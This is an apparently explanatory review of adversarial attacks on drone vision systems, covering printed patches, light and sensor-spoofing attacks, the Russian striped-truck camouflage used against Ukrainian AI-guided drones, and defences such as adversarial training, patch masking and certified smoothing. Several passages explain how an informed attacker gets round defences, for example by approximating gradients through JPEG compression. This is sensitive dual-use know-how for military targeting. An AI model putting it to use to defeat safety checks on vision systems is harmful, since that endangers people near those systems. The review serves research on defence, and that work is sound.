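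The study also shows that a patch computed on one version of a network can work less well on another. To run on the miniature drone, PULP-Frontnet stores its internal values as rounded whole numbers. When the researchers fixed the patch's positions in advance, a patch computed on the unrounded network had a mean error of 0.401 on the rounded one, compared with 0.162 for a patch computed on the rounded network itself. When they optimised the patch and its positions together, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.052 and 0.046 respectively. An attacker who has the right model in the wrong number format may therefore lose much of the effect if the positions are fixed in advance.

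### Errors in position and false obstacles

A drone that follows a person measures its distance from them afresh in each frame, but visual odometry adds up small movements, so its errors stay in the total. If a pattern makes every movement look 10 per cent shorter than it is, a drone told to fly 100 metres will fly 111 before its estimate reaches 100. If the pattern affects only the first 20 metres of the estimate, the drone overshoots by 2.2 metres. That error remains after the pattern is out of view, unless satellite navigation or a known landmark corrects it.

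Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked visual odometry in 2022 with patches at fixed positions, both in simulation and in physical experiments. According to Hanfeld and colleagues, the patches severely distorted the estimated distance travelled, and the calculation accounted for sequences of images and different viewing angles. How far this error in the estimate would take a drone off course depends on how much weight its controller gives to the camera.

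The DoubleStar attack described earlier used light to create false obstacles for a flying drone. A drone that backs away from a false obstacle also moves away from the lights, so a successful attack can drive the drone out of range. Xie and colleagues suggest first using an umbrella to bring the drone within range of such an attack, which is why they counted flights that came within 6 metres. They didn't demonstrate the two attacks together.

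DroneDJ reports that DJI objected to calling a light attack of this kind "hacking" because, in its view, the attack "can't truly take command of a drone". Yan, one of the researchers, agreed that lens hoods and changes to the avoidance software could stop the attack. DJI's distinction is reasonable for an attack that makes a drone stop or drift. FlyTrap gives an attacker somewhat more control, but only over the distance between the drone and the umbrella.

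Some systems use a vision-language-action model, which plans movement directly from camera images and an instruction, without a separate tracker. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun and colleagues attacked a driving model of this type, SimLingo, and a more conventional one. They relied on small errors that added up as the car repeatedly replanned its route, because the car could have recovered from a single steering error within a few seconds. A drone guided by such a model would also replan repeatedly from what it sees, so it could recover from a brief error too.

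### Attacks that need the drone's data

The umbrella, the flying patch and the lights all change what the camera sees, so the attacker only needs to get them into its view. Other attacks change the images or sensor readings after the drone has recorded them. The attacker must first break into the drone or its data link, but can then alter every pixel in every frame without having to account for print colours, altitude or viewing angle.

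Research on trackers includes many attacks of this second kind. Fu and colleagues designed Ad² Attack in 2022 for real-time tracking from drones. Xie and colleagues place it among attacks that alter pixels and often can't be reproduced physically. Such attacks also treat the video as a fixed recording, so they don't account for how the drone's response would change the next frame.

Tian and colleagues (2022) altered individual images for DroNet, a network that outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. Their method moves the output as far as possible from the correct value, but the attacker can't choose the direction. Hanfeld and colleagues point out that the attacker therefore has no control over the outcome and might improve the network's performance. Errors in different directions could also partly cancel out during flight.

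*Vulnerability of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles under Stealthy Perception-based Attacks* (Meng, 2023), a master's thesis at Duke University, describes an attack that combines false transformations of the camera image with manipulated sensor signals. It doesn't depend on a weakness in neural networks. The attack is hard to detect because the false signals agree with the false image. If only the image shifted, software could notice that the inertial sensors had recorded no matching movement.

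Meng simulated two tasks, following a ground vehicle and landing on a moving one. In both, the drone strayed significantly from its intended path while current intrusion detectors raised no alarm. Landing leaves less room for such an error, because a drone that is a metre out of place in the last moments may miss the vehicle's roof, while one following a car from 30 metres up can still see it.

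## Camouflage against drone vision in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold stripes began to appear on social media. Russian bloggers presented the paint as a way to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to find their targets. There is no public sign that anyone used a vision model to design the stripes, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of their effect on detection or losses.

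### What the pictures show

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted in two patterns, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. White paint seems to lie over the usual dark green, perhaps with some black.

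The trucks appeared as Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones used is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that costs $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. An operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it.

Russia had earlier placed tyres on parked aircraft. Satellite images from August 2023 show them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) also shows bomber outlines painted on the tarmac there, probably as decoys.

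The evidence for the later colour changes is thinner, and most of it comes from Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that monitors the occupied territories. In June 2026 he reported that up to 20 blue tankers and trucks a day were carrying ammunition along one route, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росіяни наростили перекидання боєприпасів через Маріуполь*. In August he reported that orange was replacing blue. OBOZ.UA's *Российскую военную технику массово перекрашивают в гражданские цвета* (2026) says he dated the first blue vehicles in Mariupol to July, which doesn't quite fit his June report.

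Russian ships have also been repainted, including a cargo ship that appeared in Istanbul in geometric paint. Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) describes small Baltic Fleet warships with house fronts painted on their hulls and stripes on their gun turrets.

| First reports | Disguise | Evidence | Basis for the supposed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Tyres on bombers | Satellite images | Inference by outside experts |
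| May 2026 | Stripes and swirls on trucks | Photographs | Russian bloggers and outside experts |
| June 2026 | Blue tankers and trucks | Andriushchenko's account | His inference that the colour is a disguise |
| August 2026 | Orange trucks | Andriushchenko's account and a video | Unknown, by his own account |
| August–September 2026 | Stripes and house fronts on ships | Photographs | Inference by outside observers |

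None of these reports quotes a Russian official on the purpose. The closest to official confirmation is a remark about the tyres by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. She said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation of Russia's motive, but the quoted remark covers only the tyres' effect on vision models. It includes no evidence of what Russian commanders intended and no figure for how much detection suffers. The tyres might also have given the aircraft some physical protection against small drones.

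In August, Andriushchenko offered three possible explanations for the orange trucks: an autumn fashion, a shortage of blue paint, or an attempt to confuse AI. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* added that nothing confirmed the AI explanation. By September, OBOZ.UA was reporting the attempt to confuse AI as his explanation, without giving any new evidence.

### Why unfamiliar paint might work

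Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model learns from a very large number of labelled images to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with each label. In pictures of Russian trucks, dark green paint and the letter "Z" would be obvious cues. If the training images contain no striped trucks, he expects the stripes to affect the detector's performance.

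Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the same explanation, that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that the truck no longer resembles the model's training images. The model can still produce a score for the truck, but there is little reason to trust it.

An adversarial patch exploits a model more directly than painted stripes do. An *Economist* article, published in Spanish translation by Infobae, compares the striped trucks with a plastic turtle from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a computer classified as a rifle in 2017. Researchers had computed the turtle's pattern to fool a model. Someone who paints stripes on a truck needs no model and doesn't depend on transfer from one model to another, but has no calculation showing that the stripes lower the detection score at all.

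Stripes are therefore closer to the control patterns in laboratory tests than to the optimised adversarial patterns. The control patterns greatly reduced model performance in Woo and Lee's digital test but had almost no effect in EVD4UAV, and a plain grey square even helped SegFormer-B0 to outline a box truck. None of these tests used striped trucks, so they show only that stripes could greatly impair drone vision, have almost no effect or make a truck easier to recognise.

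Unlike a roof patch, the paint also covers the sides, so it stays in view when a drone approaches at a slant. Altitude still limits its effect. If the light and dark stripes were each 25 centimetres wide, the simulated camera from the altitude section could no longer separate them from above about 180 metres, a height at which an eight-metre truck would still span 32 pixels. The stripes would blend into an even, pale grey, leaving the truck's outline intact in the image the detector receives. A sharper camera would record the stripes from higher up.

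Some Ukrainian experts dismiss the paint because of its history. Norman Wilkinson, a British artist, devised "dazzle" camouflage in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course. The trade publication Defense Express objects that such paint made sense only for large ships at long distances, according to UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж*. This is a good reason to doubt that stripes make a truck's speed harder to estimate, but it has little bearing on De Cubber's argument, which is about whether software recognises the truck at all.

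### Retraining

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine's developers would have to retrain their model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing them to retrain it again. Moore described the same problem with aircraft. A team might spend six months teaching a model to recognise planes covered with tyres, and the other side could put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new images and have a model retrained on them without that delay.

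How often camouflage fools the drones depends on how quickly each side adapts. In a hypothetical case where a new pattern appears every 60 days and fools the software until an update arrives, the drones would be fooled a quarter of the time if updates took 15 days and all the time if they took 60. Neither side has published its real figures. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's initiative for military technology, acknowledged that the Russians were adapting but said Ukraine was adapting faster, according to Infobae. He declined to discuss specifics with RFE/RL.

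Repainting one truck is cheap, but every truck needs a new coat, whereas developers can copy a retrained model to a whole fleet of drones. They may not need to wait for photographs. Newdick notes that they can train models quickly in a digital environment, where software can put many patterns on the same truck. It is unclear how well that would work against a steady supply of new designs. A model trained on enough of them might come to rely on the truck's shape, which would make new paint less effective.

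Stripes could also backfire because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Newdick suggests that developers could train drones to detect the pattern.

### Heat and human eyes

Paint that changes a truck's colour does little to hide the heat of its engine. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, therefore expects dazzle paint to offer very little protection from a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. She is quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adds that the protection depends heavily on how the software combines visible-light and thermal images and on whether the paint reduces the heat the camera detects.

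Tyres may be better camouflage than paint in infrared, because rubber warms and cools differently from the metal beneath it. That would matter at Engels-2, since around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine was acquiring cruise missiles that find targets by infrared imaging.

A person who sees a striped truck will recognise it at once, and will probably notice it sooner than a green one. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. In July 2026 people still flew most combat drones remotely, according to Infobae. But jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that electronic warfare has pushed developers towards drones that can work without a link. Stripes might work against such a drone once it has lost its link. Electronic warfare has also pushed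 Ukraine back towards drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but stripes would hardly work against these because the pilot stays in control.

Brave1 says that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human" and that AI may help with parts of the process. RFE/RL reports that some experts have suggested the Hornet can find and strike a target entirely by itself. If a human does authorize every strike, the paint might still stop the software from flagging a truck, so that an operator who oversees several drones never looks at it. It might also make the drone lose the truck after the operator has chosen it.

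Accounts differ on which stage of the Hornet's flight the Russians want the camouflage to disrupt. A Russian blogger cited by France 24 points to the final phase, while Newdick assumes the aim is to escape the earlier search. The camouflage seems more likely to work during the search. Once an operator has selected the truck, a tracker only has to follow the same object from frame to frame, and bold stripes may make that easier.

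### No measured effect

The public evidence consists of predictions and claims. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that a Russian channel, Military Informant, doubted that the stripes would affect the AI in current attack drones and said the question could only be settled in practice. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way". He gave no figures, and he has an obvious interest in discouraging the Russians. If his pilots choose their targets by eye, his claim could be true even if the stripes fool software completely.

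Testing whether the stripes hide trucks from drone software would require counting the striped and plain trucks that passed along the same roads in the same weeks, and how many of each the software flagged. Videos of burning striped trucks would show only that the paint doesn't always work, because the trucks that drones overlook wouldn't appear in them. Ukraine's forces may have part of the data for this comparison in their drones' recordings, but publishing it would help the Russians choose their next pattern.

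### Deception that pays even when it fails

Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, makes a wider case for deceiving autonomous weapons in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (War on the Rocks, October 2026). Armies once aimed their deceptions mainly at the enemy commander. Maurin argues that they should now also target the automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, including its speed.

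He proposes judging a deception by whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and by whether the deception gives the deceiver more freedom to act. In his clearest example, from air defence, Russia sends unarmed drones alongside armed ones and fits the decoys with a lens that gives them a similar radar signature. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

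By this standard, a pattern could be worth painting even if it hid very few trucks, because it might still occupy the people who label images and retrain models. Marijan likewise sees the stripes as part of a war of attrition, in which each side tries to waste the other's resources. Maurin expects a new disguise to work only briefly, until a system trained on confirmed examples can recognise it.

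His own evidence is that he made a false radio call at Pokrovsk and watched Russian soldiers react to it. He states that he is proposing an effect on automated classifiers and has not observed one. He also runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. China's army takes the idea seriously, however. According to Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, it trains troops to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them.

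### The risk to civilians

Retraining a model to detect disguised vehicles can make it flag civilian ones. De Cubber warns that a model trained to recognize military buses shouldn't also flag school buses. Marijan worries that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Neither cites an actual case, but Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that military and civilian vehicles share.

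In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles use a road each day, and 50 of them are military. A cautious model flags 30 of the military vehicles and 1 per cent of the civilian ones, or about ten, so three quarters of its alerts are correct. Developers then broaden the model until it flags 45 of the military vehicles but also 10 per cent of the civilian ones, so 95 of its 140 daily alerts are for civilian vehicles. If the operator wrongly approves one in 50 of those civilian alerts, attacks on civilian vehicles rise from about one every five days to almost two a day, even though a human has authorised every strike.

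Zebra stripes are rare on civilian lorries, so a model can learn to recognise them with relatively little risk to other traffic. But blue and orange are common on tankers, road-repair lorries and municipal vehicles, so a model that learns to treat orange lorries as military targets will usually be wrong. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* infers that drone operators have to spend time checking such vehicles before a strike, and may let some military ones pass.

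UNN's *Цивільний щит* (2026) reports that Russian forces have moved fuel in milk tankers and routed military vehicles among civilian traffic. Thermal cameras can't distinguish a tanker full of military fuel from one full of milk, because their engines are equally warm. Human eyesight, on which the case against zebra stripes largely rests, can't distinguish them either. An operator who has heard such reports has reason to suspect every tanker, including those that carry milk.

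## Defences in the vision software

Most research on defending drone vision aims to develop software that can handle new patterns without being retrained for each one. Some methods change the detector's training, some clean each image before the detector processes it, and others check the software's behaviour for signs of an attack. Changing the training has produced the best aerial results so far, without adding to the drone's computing load.

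### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can stop every existing patch and still fail against one computed to get past it. Adaptive evaluation tests for this by giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Suppose D is a step that cleans the image, x(p) is the image with pattern p in the scene, and s is the detector's score for the car. An attacker who ignores the defence lowers s(x(p)), while an informed attacker lowers

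s(D(x(p))).

If a defence alters the image before it reaches the model, a gradient-based attack has to compute the gradient through that alteration, which can be difficult. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a small change to a pixel often leaves the result the same and the gradient is zero. An attack that relies on the gradient stalls, and the defence looks stronger than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that several published defences owed their apparent strength to this effect. An attacker can get round it by running the real compression to get the score but computing the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged.

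### Training on altered images

Adversarial training computes attacks while the model is learning and teaches the model to resist them. If θ stands for the model's internal settings and L for its error, the method looks for

min_θ E[max_p L(θ, x(p))].

In adversarial training, an inner step finds the pattern that does most harm to the current model, and an outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. This takes many extra calculations per image, and the two steps can keep reacting to each other without converging. *ARMOR* cites a detector that lost 36 per cent of its mAP on clean images through such training. *ARMOR* also reports a test of the method on fewer than 1,000 aerial images, where it was unstable and gave poor results in every setting.

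They therefore replaced the computed attacks with simpler changes. They took a version of YOLOv3 that could already detect cars and trained it further on 780 images of the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed. They added weather effects and put patches of random pixels on the cars. In a second phase, they painted everything outside the boxes around the cars black, so that the detector had to learn from the cars themselves. In a third phase, they mixed ordinary images back in. The table shows the average confidence for cars in the test images as they added each step.

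| Training | Clean images | Patch computed for the original detector | Patch computed against the newly trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street images only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With weather effects | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| With the final mixed phase | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Black backgrounds made the largest difference against the informed attacker, but they also caused many false alarms. The detector had apparently learned to classify anything not painted black as a car, and its average precision on clean images fell to 0.64. The mixed phase restored that precision to 1.00.

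The full method passed this adaptive test, but not by a wide margin. About a quarter of the patched cars still scored below the usual threshold of 0.50, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve with their reported standard deviation of 0.20. The researchers then varied the attack, apparently one change at a time. The strongest version, which started from random pixels instead of an existing patch, lowered the average score to 0.48. An attacker who combined the successful changes might lower it further.

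The weaker detectors did better on average precision than on confidence. With weather effects alone, the informed attacker cut the average confidence to 0.14, but average precision stayed at 0.95. The detector still scored the cars above almost everything else in the image, so a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms. Lowering the threshold may not work elsewhere. The camera on this street was fixed, and the 63 test images came from the end of the same sequence as the training images, so the detector had been trained on much the same background.

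A second test used 541 images from a moving drone over a crowded car park.

| Pattern on the roof | Original detector | Trained on site images with weather effects | *ARMOR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Patch computed for the original detector | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Patch computed against each detector | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Here the full method kept most of its confidence even against an informed attacker. Training on images of the site also helped much more than it had on the street, but the informed attacker still reduced average confidence to below 0.50.

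The physical tests were easier on the defence because the researchers printed only patches computed for the original detector. On real car roofs, the average confidence was 0.75 with the full method and 0.38 with site images and weather effects alone. The researchers also drove three palm-sized model cars past the camera to add motion blur. The patches still cut the original detector's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.11. The detector trained with the full method averaged 0.59 with the patch but only 0.65 without it, while the detector trained without black backgrounds and random patches averaged 0.95 without the patch. The full method had taught the detector to rely on the appearance of sharp cars, which made it worse at detecting moving cars, a common task for drones.

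Chen and Chu argue that limited onboard computing forces drone operators to use lighter detectors, which are easier to attack. *ARMOR* repeats the training with YOLOv11n, which takes up 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for the larger detector. The smaller model's average confidence was 0.68 both with and without a patch. But that patch was computed for the larger detector, so the result shows only that it transferred poorly. It doesn't show whether the smaller model would withstand an attack designed for it.

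Chen and Chu describe GFANet, a network which Wang and colleagues designed in 2023 to segment aerial images. Under several attacks, it labelled more than 80 per cent of pixels correctly, while another network got between 15 and 24 per cent right. These attacks alter pixels throughout a digital image, so the result doesn't show how GFANet would handle a printed patch.

### Does ordinary robustness help?

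An object detector on a drone must already handle changes in height, angle and weather. Researchers call these changes nuisances because they alter the picture without changing which objects are in it. *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) proposed training a detector to be unaffected by them. One part of the software predicts the nuisance, such as the altitude, from the detector's internal features. Training then adjusts those features so that the prediction fails but the detector still finds the objects.

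A detector trained this way should work more evenly across a flight, but it won't necessarily resist a patch. The linear approximation from the first section shows why. If a pattern has n pixel values and g is the gradient of the score, a small random change of total size r typically shifts the score by about r‖g‖/√n. A change of the same size that follows the gradient shifts it by r‖g‖, which is √n times as much. A two-metre patch seen from 30 metres spans 47 by 47 pixels with three colour values each, so √n is about 81. From 120 metres it is about 21. Training on random changes therefore does little to prepare a detector for the worst change an attacker can find, although the attacker's advantage shrinks with altitude. The calculation ignores the effect that any patch has by covering part of the car.

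The *ARMOR* results fit this account. Adding weather effects doubled the detector's confidence, from 0.18 to 0.36, when the patch had been computed for another version of the detector, but barely helped against the informed attacker.

Mei and colleagues' rankings are less consistent. The three detectors that did best in fog, rain and snow came third to fifth against one type of patch placed on the target, and two of them came first and second against another. Against the CBA attack, one of the three came fifth and the other two ranked lower. Robustness to weather may therefore accompany resistance to some patches but not others. Because these rankings compare different detectors, they don't show what would happen if one detector were trained to ignore the weather.

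### Finding a patch and covering it

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a step before it. The software searches each camera frame for an area that resembles a patch, covers or alters that area, and passes the image to the detector. *Segment and Complete* (2021) trains a separate network to find the area. *PatchZero* (Xu, 2023) repaints it with average pixel values, on the assumption that patches are highly textured and look different from natural images. *AntiStyler* (2026) needs no training and masks pixels whose style looks random.

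Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, use statistics instead. Their software divides the image into windows and measures the mutual information between each window X and its neighbours Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

The software measures how well the pixel values in one window of the image predict those around it. Adversarial patches tend to score unusually high on this measure. The software simplifies the most unusual windows, keeping 85 to 90 per cent of their information, which is meant to make the patch's pattern ineffective.

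In a test on photographs of people taken at ground level, the defence raised performance under attack from 14.28 to 92.86 per cent. These percentages match 2 and 13 successes out of 14, so the test may have been very small. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker might do better, but report no such attack.

These methods work less well on views from a drone, partly because a patch designed for use at altitude has little fine texture, and distance and motion blur it further. The patches in the *ARMOR* tests were smooth for this reason. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, worked well against random pixels but raised the average confidence under a computed patch only from 0.36 to 0.42.

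*PAD* (2024), which combines mutual information with differences in how well parts of the image compress, raised it to 0.48. In one example, *PAD* found only one of two patches, possibly because a construction site in the picture looked just as unusual. *Segment and Recover* (2025) likewise reports that existing defences, designed mainly for stationary scenes, struggle when patches vary in size, position and orientation.

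The average confidence with each of these defences was no higher than 0.30 against patches computed for the underlying detector. *ARMOR* computed those patches without including the compression or masking in the calculation, so an attacker who did include it might lower the scores further. It tested its own method against patches that did take the defence into account. *PatchZero* trains against attackers who know about the defence and reports strong results, but its aerial images came from a dataset in which a model gives one label to a whole scene, which is much easier than finding a small car in it.

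The second problem is that covering a patch also covers the car. The window that worked best for Chattopadhyay and colleagues was 50 pixels wide, larger than most labelled objects in VisDrone. A smaller window would fit the objects better but contain fewer pixels for judging whether anything is unusual. In the *ARMOR* example, the detector still missed the car after *PAD* had found and masked its patch.

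### Restoring what the patch hides

In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) addressed this second problem by trying to reconstruct the part of the vehicle under the patch. They pasted ordinary textures, such as weaves and stripes, onto vehicles in VisDrone photographs and trained a small network to recover the original image. The training used neither adversarial patches nor the detector the network was meant to protect, so an operator can change the detector without retraining the defence.

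The defence reduced the attack success rate from 84 to 59 per cent, averaged over detectors, vehicle classes and thresholds. The tests used seven detectors and patches that covered 20 per cent of the box around each vehicle.

The control patterns explain much of the remaining failure to detect vehicles. Without the defence, a plain grey patch of the same size hid 53 per cent of the vehicles, so perfectly masking every adversarial patch in grey would still have left about half of them undetected. Pathak and colleagues also built a masking version of their network and found that masking alone wasn't enough.

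Restoration reduced the grey patch's success by 13 per cent, to about 46 per cent, and the computed patch's advantage over it shrank from 31 to about 13 percentage points. The defence removed more than half the effect of the pattern's design but recovered little of what the patch physically hid. This is unsurprising, because the network can only estimate what lies under the patch.

Pathak and colleagues excluded the smallest vehicles from their test by removing objects that filled less than 0.1 per cent of the image. That threshold is equivalent to a square about 20 pixels wide in the 640 × 640 image their detectors use. A patch on a vehicle of that size spans only about 9 pixels, and the patch leaves little of the vehicle visible from which to reconstruct the part the patch covers.

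They also placed printed patches on toy cars at 1:50 scale and photographed them from 1 to 6 feet, equivalent to about 15 to 91 metres at full scale. They show a case in which the defence made a hidden car detectable again, but they give no success rate and report no attack computed against the defence. They warn that a pattern unlike the training textures would probably defeat the defence, and because the restoring network is differentiable, an attacker with a copy could search for such a pattern directly.

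### Looking at what influenced the decision

An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed to a model's decision. One simple version multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by its gradient:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ.

If the map shows that a small area of the roof largely determined the decision and the rest of the car hardly mattered, a second program can flag the decision as suspicious, but it does not correct the image.

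*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this idea to drone guidance. It proposes two networks that use such explanations to detect attacks on a drone flown by a learned policy, and reports that one works in real time. The attacks manipulate the drone's sensor data, so the result doesn't show how well the method would detect a printed pattern.

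Attribution is better suited to guidance than to detection, because a guidance network always issues a command that can be explained. When a hiding attack succeeds, the detector produces no box, so the software would have to examine places where the detector reported nothing. That could require a separate gradient calculation for each of the many candidate locations in a frame.

When a normal car fills only 20 by 20 pixels, the result depends on a small group of pixels even without an attack, so a concentrated map is weak evidence of one. An informed attacker could also add a term to the calculation used to design the pattern so that the map looks ordinary, though this would weaken the pattern somewhat.

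### Comparing frames

A frame-consistency check compares the detector's boxes across successive frames. It uses the drone's movement to predict where each object should appear next, and raises an alarm when an object vanishes or changes implausibly. It needs far less computing power than a second vision model because it processes a few numbers per object.

The drone's changing view can help a check that compares current detections with earlier ones. The roof patch simulated by Shrestha and colleagues worked best from almost overhead, so a drone flying towards a patched car might detect it from the side and then lose it when passing above, although detection should normally get easier as the car gets closer. But if the detector misses the car from the start, perhaps because it is too small at a distance, the check has no earlier detection to use.

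A check that raises an alarm when a tracked car disappears will also raise false alarms when trees, glare or other vehicles hide the car. If a drone follows 50 parked cars and these ordinary causes interrupt 2 per cent of the tracks each minute, the check will raise one false alarm a minute, and an operator will soon start ignoring the alarms. Waiting for a longer gap before raising the alarm would reduce false alarms but give a short attack time to succeed.

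Defences of this kind do poorly against attacks designed to evade them. FlyTrap patterns recomputed to evade PercepGuard nearly always succeeded. Those tests used trackers following a person at close range. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on roof patches, where the attacker would have to control how the pattern's effect changes along the drone's whole path.

### Proving a limited guarantee

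A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result by more than a certain amount. The proof holds against adaptive attacks within that limit, but an attacker can exceed it.

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each and combines the results. With noise of standard deviation σ, suppose an attacker changes the image by a total of R, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The median score after the attack must then lie between the

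Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

quantiles of the scores before it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If R equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles, which is a useful guarantee.

A patch changes the image too much for smoothing to give a useful guarantee. If a patch of 47 by 47 pixels changes each colour value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, R is about 24. With σ at 0.25, the guaranteed range then runs practically from the lowest score to the highest. In the street test in *ARMOR*, smoothing did badly even against random patches, which cut the average confidence from 0.91 to 0.46.

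Other certified methods, designed for patches, run the model on versions of the image with different parts removed. If one version contains none of the patch but enough of the object, the model will still find the object, whatever the patch looks like. ObjectSeeker applies this idea to detectors, but *ARMOR* notes that it fails against large or multiple patches, and a car park could contain several patches.

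Aerial views make the requirement hard to meet. If a patch 1.2 metres long lies in the middle of a car 4.5 metres long, 1.65 metres is left clear at each end. With the simulated camera at 60 metres, that is about 20 pixels, so the detector would have to recognise a car from its bonnet or boot alone.

These guarantees can also greatly reduce accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared defences on everyday photographs, using a classifier that was about 79 per cent accurate without an attack. Against one well-known patch, accuracy was 31 per cent with PatchGuard and 35 per cent with de-randomised smoothing, both certified methods, and 69 per cent with *PatchBlock*. But *PatchBlock*'s figure applies to the attack they tried, whereas a certified result holds for every patch within its limit.

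### The cost on board

Some of these methods take too long to run on a drone in flight. According to *ARMOR*, randomised smoothing requires thousands of detector runs per frame. On the search-and-rescue drone in the first section, which needs 48 milliseconds per run, 2,000 runs would take 96 seconds.

| Defence | Extra time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| *ARMOR* | None after training | Any that runs the detector |
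| Pathak and colleagues | About 4 per cent of the detection time | Not stated |
| *PatchBlock*, detecting people | 0.78 s | Jetson Orin |
| *PatchBlock*, detecting people | 1.38 s | Jetson Orin Nano |

The two Jetson boards are compact computers for robots and similar machines. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover about 8 metres while the Orin cleaned one image and 14 metres while the Orin Nano did. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless describe the extra load as negligible, because their defence runs on the main processor while the vision model runs on the graphics processor. The two processors can work at the same time, but the slower one limits how many images the drone can process. With small images on the Orin Nano, the defence took 0.32 seconds per image and the classifiers took between 0.07 and 0.11. Unless the main processor can clean several images at once without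 slowing down, the drone would process about three images a second instead of nine or more.

A slow defence can still be useful if the drone doesn't apply it to every frame. A drone that maps parked cars could check one image every few seconds, or the operator could check recorded images after landing. These options are less suitable for a drone that steers by its camera, because it may already have moved if a warning arrives a second late.

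## Safeguards in deployment

An operator can limit the harm from a vision model's failures without changing the model. The drone can check its camera images against other sensors, look again from another position, act alone only in tested conditions, or ask a person. These measures also help with fog, glare and ordinary mistakes, so they are useful even where adversarial patterns are rare. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, because most tests with printed patterns measured the vision model alone rather than a fully equipped drone.

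### Comparing the camera with other sensors

Lidar helps against patches that hide objects, because a flat print on a roof hardly changes the shape that the lidar records. Like a camera, lidar captures less detail from higher up. If a lidar points straight down and its beams are 0.2° apart in both directions, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide reflects about 740 of them from 30 metres and 185 from 60. That is enough to reveal a car-sized box, but perhaps not to distinguish a car from a skip.

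A thermal camera helps against the same attack, except when the car and the road are equally warm. But Long and colleagues designed their printed patches to attack detectors that combine colour and infrared images, so adding a thermal camera doesn't guarantee an independent check. Some objects can mislead several sensors without any computed pattern. A full-size dummy car with a heater inside has the colour, shape and warmth of a real one, and a tarpaulin over a real car changes all three.

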